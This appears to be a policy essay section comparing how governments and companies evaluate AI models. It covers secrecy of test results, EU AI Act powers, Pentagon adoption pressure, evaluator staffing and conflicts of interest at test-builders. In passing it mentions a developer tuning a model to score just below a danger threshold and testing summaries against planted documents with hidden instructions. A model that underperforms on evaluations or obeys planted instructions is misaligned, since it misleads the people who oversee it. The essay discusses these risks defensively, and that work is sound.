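Officials who favour secrecy have good reasons. Criminals can use a report that ranks models by their skill at cyberattacks to choose one, and a report on weak safeguards to learn which safeguards to attack. Publication can also contaminate a test, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Secrecy also helps examiners get access, because companies are more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets. The June order promises such protection.

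The arguments for publication are about equally strong. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, points out in a letter to the White House that CAISI's earlier reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepts that the NSA should have a role but asks that CAISI publish as much as possible. Publication also lets outside readers find errors, as they did in the Princeton group's formula for consistency. If reports come out regularly, political interference is easier to notice because people will ask about a missing one.

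Buyers who can't see government results have to rely on companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given CAISI's 40 evaluations and UK AISI's reports, but insurers can't use evaluations that aren't shared with them.

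The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, attack methods and unpatched weaknesses, while procedures, such as the number of runs and the time allowed, have the strongest case for publication. DualChem shows that an evaluator can publish scores while keeping the questions secret. It is harder to decide whether to publish the results themselves. An official statement that a model is good at hacking adds little if the model is already on sale, since its developer has often announced this already. If the model is unreleased, rivals and foreign governments could learn something new from the statement.

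### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no power to block a release, but it publishes much more. It reported the number of runs, the cost and the setup error that helped the models in the Zero Energy test, and it described its own faulty instructions in its report on the July incident. American readers can therefore judge those British tests better than most US government tests. These reports also weaken the claim that national security rules out publication, although UK AISI chooses what to leave out and outsiders can't see how much it omits.

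The European Commission has legal powers that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate a risk to society at large, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

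These powers let the Commission compel an unwilling company to take part, which the American framework can't do. The Commission still needs test questions, skilled staff and a realistic network for models to attack, and a developer that cooperates only under orders may explain less than one that volunteers. The act also protects trade secrets, so the Commission can't publish everything it learns.

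The act doesn't set an acceptable error rate for claims summaries, so a European insurer would still need its own tests. The Commission could examine the commercial model behind a European intelligence agency's assistant, but the act doesn't apply to the assistant itself if the agency uses it only for national security.

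## Whether companies and governments face the same problem

A European insurer and a European intelligence agency come under different laws, but each still has to find out for itself whether a model can summarise its documents. CSIS holds that Silicon Valley and the Pentagon both struggle to tell whether AI works in the real world, although much of its essay is about how defence differs from commerce. A fuller argument that companies and governments share one problem needs six premises:

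1. Both use the same general-purpose models, from a few suppliers.
2. Neither can fully specify good work in advance.
3. The most relevant test cases are private or classified, so neither can borrow the other's test.
4. Both depend on the supplier for access and information.
5. Both compete for the few people who understand the work and also know how to measure it.
6. Both face pressure to adopt models before the evidence is in.

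If all six are true, an evaluation method that works for an insurer should mostly work for an agency, and the two could save money by developing it together.

### The same models in different versions

The Pentagon already gives its staff commercial models. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes GenAI.mil, a website that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in December 2025. The site started with Google's Gemini, and Hegseth said a month later that xAI's Grok would follow. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The strategy aims to give three million people access to such models, at every level of classification.

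However, the military's Gemini is a special government version. Hegseth also wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A model with fewer constraints might summarise a report on bomb-making that the ordinary version refuses to process, so test results for one version may not apply to the other. Some government bodies also get new models late. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the US agency defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

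These differences affect some test results more than others. Finding an injury on page 40 of a file probably depends on the underlying model, while refusals depend on safeguards that a supplier can change for one customer. An agency with access to both versions could run them on the same 200 public documents and count how often only one produces an acceptable summary. If that happens no more often than it does between two runs of the same version, commercial tests of summarising are a fair guide for the agency.

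### Good work that nobody can fully specify

The main objection, from CSIS, is that commercial work has a price and military plans don't. An insurance claim does have a visible outcome, since the insurer pays it and closes the file, but the amount paid may still be wrong. If 500 customers a year are underpaid because a summary left out an injury, and one in five notices, the insurer hears about only 100 of them.

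How well anyone can specify good work depends more on the task than on the sector. Companies and governments both have some tasks that can be specified completely, such as matching an invoice to an order. But a company deciding whether to enter a new market has no better answer key than a general planning a campaign. Similarly, a company and an intelligence agency that each buy an assistant to write summaries can't list every feature of a good summary in advance. The agency may be slightly ahead, because it can turn the intelligence community's written standards for analysts into checks.

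### Tests that neither can borrow

The insurer and the agency can share their rules for drawing a sample, instructions for graders, formulas for sampling error and the software that runs the tests, because none of these reveals any individual case. They can't share the insurer's customer medical notes or the agency's classified reports, and neither set of documents would suit the other's assistant anyway.

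The savings would be limited because much of the cost is expert labour on the private cases. In the insurer's plan, handlers spend about 53 hours checking summaries of 630 files, and borrowed software wouldn't reduce that time. The agency's analysts would have to do the same work on their own reports. So although the third premise makes the two problems look alike, it also means each organisation has to solve much of its problem alone.

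### Dependence on the supplier

The insurer pays about $20,000 a year to run its model, which gives it almost no power over a company the size of Google. The Pentagon, with three million potential users, can set conditions. Hegseth wants suppliers to make new models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and wants contracts to allow "any lawful use". These conditions would give the Pentagon faster access to models and more freedom in using them, but its testers would learn nothing more about how a supplier trained or tested a model.

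A state can also use the law to get access to a model. The European Commission can demand access, but the American framework for testing models before release depends on developers' consent. Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a proposal for government testing, objects that developers control what evaluators test, how they test it and what the public learns. IFP adds that companies keep much of what they know about their models secret because of competition, and that policymakers get infrequent and rather general briefings.

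This dependence matters more for some questions than for others. A buyer can find out whether an assistant works by testing the product on sale, but an examiner looking for dangerous abilities needs a version without safeguards, which usually only the developer can supply. Government examiners without the legal power to demand that version may therefore depend on suppliers more than the insurer does.

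### Competition for evaluators

Government examiners have small budgets and need expensive staff. IFP assumes that a technical employee at CAISI earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 in total. It puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, including part of a temporary loan, which would pay for about 43 such employees if none of it went to computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to an advertisement for a director, and counts more than 100 of them as technical.

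IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP consulted evaluation organisations, which might gain from a larger budget, but the administration agrees that CAISI needs more money. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

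Pay is part of the difficulty for governments. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at about $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even median AI specialists. Governments can make exceptions, and Hegseth ordered his department to use special hiring and pay powers. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes exceptions to Britain's recruitment rules that helped UK AISI compete for specialists. UK AISI's leaders include people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so governments recruit from the same pool as companies and sometimes succeed.

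The professionals who write and grade test questions are expensive too. In the pay data that Esposito and Zhang analysed, experts in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The quarter of experts with the hardest tasks and rarest qualifications earned 35 to 50% more. The data come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. They also exclude anyone who turned the work down because it paid too little, so some premium would appear even if experts weren't scarce.

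Still, the two buyers need mostly different people. To grade the tests, the insurer needs experienced claims handlers, whom it already employs, and the agency needs analysts with security clearances. Neither group could do the other's grading. The buyers compete only for the statisticians and engineers who design the tests.

The US government also caused some of its own shortage by abolishing posts, which higher salaries can't fix. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office from 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025 to 30 in June, though the number recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from GAO, whose auditors work for Congress. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly for other reasons. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee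 some programmes. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), an IT official at the Agriculture Department blamed cuts for making human review of AI "untenable".

### Pressure to adopt early

Hegseth's strategy is the clearest documented case of pressure on the government side. It lists "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also tells staff that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The 30-day target for new models leaves little time for trials, given that the first stage of the release in the insurer's plan takes about a month by itself.

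This approach has a reasonable argument behind it, because real use produces evidence that no laboratory test can. Hegseth wants feedback from users within days and measures of how AI affects missions. But he also wants to measure how much staff use the systems, and heavy use doesn't show that decisions have improved. The strategy shows that the Pentagon's testers are under pressure, but it doesn't show which tests they have skipped as a result.

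Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. ITPro's *Australia’s biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, which the staff union disputed. Weeks later the bank reversed the decision and admitted an error, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. Even an accurate count of calls would have been weak evidence that the bot worked, because calls can also fall for other reasons, including customers giving up on the bot.

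Surveys suggest the bank was not unusual. CIO Dive cites an IBM report in which 77% of organisations were adopting AI faster than they could govern it, and a survey by the AI company Writer in which 61% of executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead the change. eCommerceNews Australia reports that in a survey of 260 practitioners at large organisations, three-quarters of the software developers and engineers thought their employer had deployed AI agents before it was fully prepared. These percentages are rough, because IBM and Writer both sell AI products and respondents may mean different things by "fully prepared". But they are consistent with the two documented cases, and the sixth premise is probably the soundest.

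### Where the problems differ

The bank could reverse its decision within weeks, and many companies have made similar reversals. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* cites a survey by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% of large companies had rolled back an agent. An insurer that underpays a customer can send the rest later with interest, but the intelligence agency can't go back and act on a warning its analysts never saw.

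For this reason, the agency can't copy the insurer's error budget. Suppose its assistant drops a warning from 1% of summaries, or 500 a year, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. If one dropped warning in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the expected cost is $500 million a year. If one in a million does, the expected cost is $5 million a year. The agency has no data to determine which rate is closer to the truth. It could instead require the assistant to drop no more warnings than analysts miss when they skim the reports themselves.

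But some government errors are easy to reverse, and some commercial errors are not. A benefits office can correct a wrong payment, while a health insurer that wrongly refuses urgent treatment may be unable to repair the harm.

**Feedback.** The insurer handles 200 files a working day, and a large company may see thousands of customer outcomes a day. The agency might face two serious crises a year. At that rate, it would need about 50 years, or 100 crises, to estimate how often its assistant helps in a crisis to within 10 percentage points. The agency can still check every day whether summaries keep the warnings in the reports, but it will rarely learn whether keeping them made a difference.

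CSIS stresses that a military adversary constantly tries to hide its intentions. Some insurance claimants lie too, but most are honest, and a successful fraud usually costs the insurer no more than the policy limit. A foreign intelligence service can work for months on one deception. It may also be able to buy access to the commercial model behind a government agency's assistant, try a thousand versions of a false report, and plant the one that the model summarises most convincingly. An insurer that uses a commercial model faces the same danger in a milder form.

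Companies and public bodies answer for their mistakes in different ways. An insurance customer who is underpaid can complain to a regulator or sue, and the insurer bears the cost. People harmed because a government agency missed a warning may never learn that the agency had received it, and they can't switch to another agency. Public bodies answer to legislators and auditors instead. The Government Accountability Office reported the effects of Hegseth's cuts to four congressional committees, but only 13 months after he ordered the cuts.

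### One evaluation for two assistants

The insurer and the agency could share some parts of an evaluation:

| Part of the evaluation | Could one version serve both? |
|---|---|
| Software that runs the tests | Yes, if the agency can install it on its closed network |
| Formulas for sampling error and judge error | Yes |
| Public documents for shortlisting models | Yes, if the commercial and government versions behave alike |
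| List of error types | Partly: both need to count omissions and invented facts, but only the agency needs to count lost warnings about sources |
| Tests with planted documents | Partly: both should look for hidden instructions, but the agency also has to test for elaborate deception |
| Trials with users | The design, but not the results |
| Private documents and expert labels | No |
| Acceptable error rates | No |

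The public documents could be court records or accident reports, which contain important details that a summary might omit. Each buyer would test its shortlisted models on these and on its own files, then announce only whether the two rankings agreed. This would help other buyers judge whether the public test predicts performance on private documents, without revealing anything about a claim or an intelligence report. Two unrelated rankings would put four models in the same order one time in 24, so a single match would be weak evidence, but matches from ten buyers would be strong evidence.

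### What the sectors already share

Companies and governments already share some software. UK AISI released Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar one called Moonshot. Both come with many public benchmarks installed, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide is for outside evaluators, and the network expects both businesses and governments to need their services. In one example, a company may want a hiring tool to find every strong candidate or to exclude every weak one, and the evaluator has to know which before choosing a score.

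The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out how to build a new test, how to interpret the results, and how to run uplift trials or adversarial tests, though it refers readers to other work on some of these. Both buyers could use it for their shortlists but would need other help with the later stages.

Governments and companies also build tests together. Scale and CAISI have worked under a joint research agreement since February 2025, and DualChem was the first benchmark to result from it. Scale builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government contributes subject expertise and interprets the results. Scale has similar arrangements with Britain, South Korea and other countries.

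IFP recommends a similar division of labour. It wants few CAISI staff to test general ability, which industry already does well, and more to work on dangers such as biological weapons, where the government has expertise and secret information that companies lack. Companies would benefit from the results only if they could see them, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. ABC News notes that OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

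### Test-builders with two kinds of customer

In May 2026 Scale proposed making outside evaluators the "backbone" of government testing. Agencies would choose the dangers to investigate, evaluators would build and run the tests, and developers would provide access to their models. Scale argues this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies. It told FedScoop that it could repeat the DualChem process in any field the government cares about, an attractive offer for an examiner with a few dozen staff.

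But Scale also works for the leading developers, so its tests could embarrass its own customers. Meta, which develops models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. Scale also sells developers access to experts who produce data. An expert who writes a secret chemistry question for the government could unintentionally leak it by later writing a similar training example for a developer. There is no evidence that this has happened with DualChem. Still, to rely on Scale's promise of impartial evaluation, the government has to trust a company that earns money from both the government and the developers.

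A test-builder can favour a customer without falsifying any score. Esposito and Zhang describe the effect with a formula for the weight *ω* of a test item:

*ω* = *ω*₀ + *λℓa*

Here *ω*₀ is the weight the item would have without outside influence, *ℓ* is the effort a company puts into influencing the test, *λ* is how easily the test's designers are swayed, and *a* shows whether the item favours that company. For example, suppose model A scores 90% on coding and 60% on chemistry, while model B scores 80% and 75%. If both subjects count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If coding counts for 70%, A wins by 81 to 78.5. Esposito and Zhang expect most such influence to come through the choice of items, which outsiders can't check if the items are secret.

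In Scale's proposal, the government sets the subject and interprets the results, which provides some protection. But officials need enough expertise to notice a badly chosen set of questions, and a shortage of that expertise is the main reason for hiring an outside evaluator. The government could require evaluators to disclose their customers and use separate staff for government and company work. It could also have a second organisation write 100 questions of equal difficulty. If a model did much better on the original 600 than on the new 100, the original questions might have leaked, though a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, making them less dependent on the companies they test.

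Publicly funded evaluators can still have conflicts of interest. Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office both to speed up the adoption of AI and to write benchmarks of models' "objectivity" for use in purchasing. (The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) Because the office has to report each month on how fast it deploys models, it has little reason to write a test that many of them would fail. The Pentagon's separate test office could provide a check, but in January it had only about half as many civilian positions as before the cuts.
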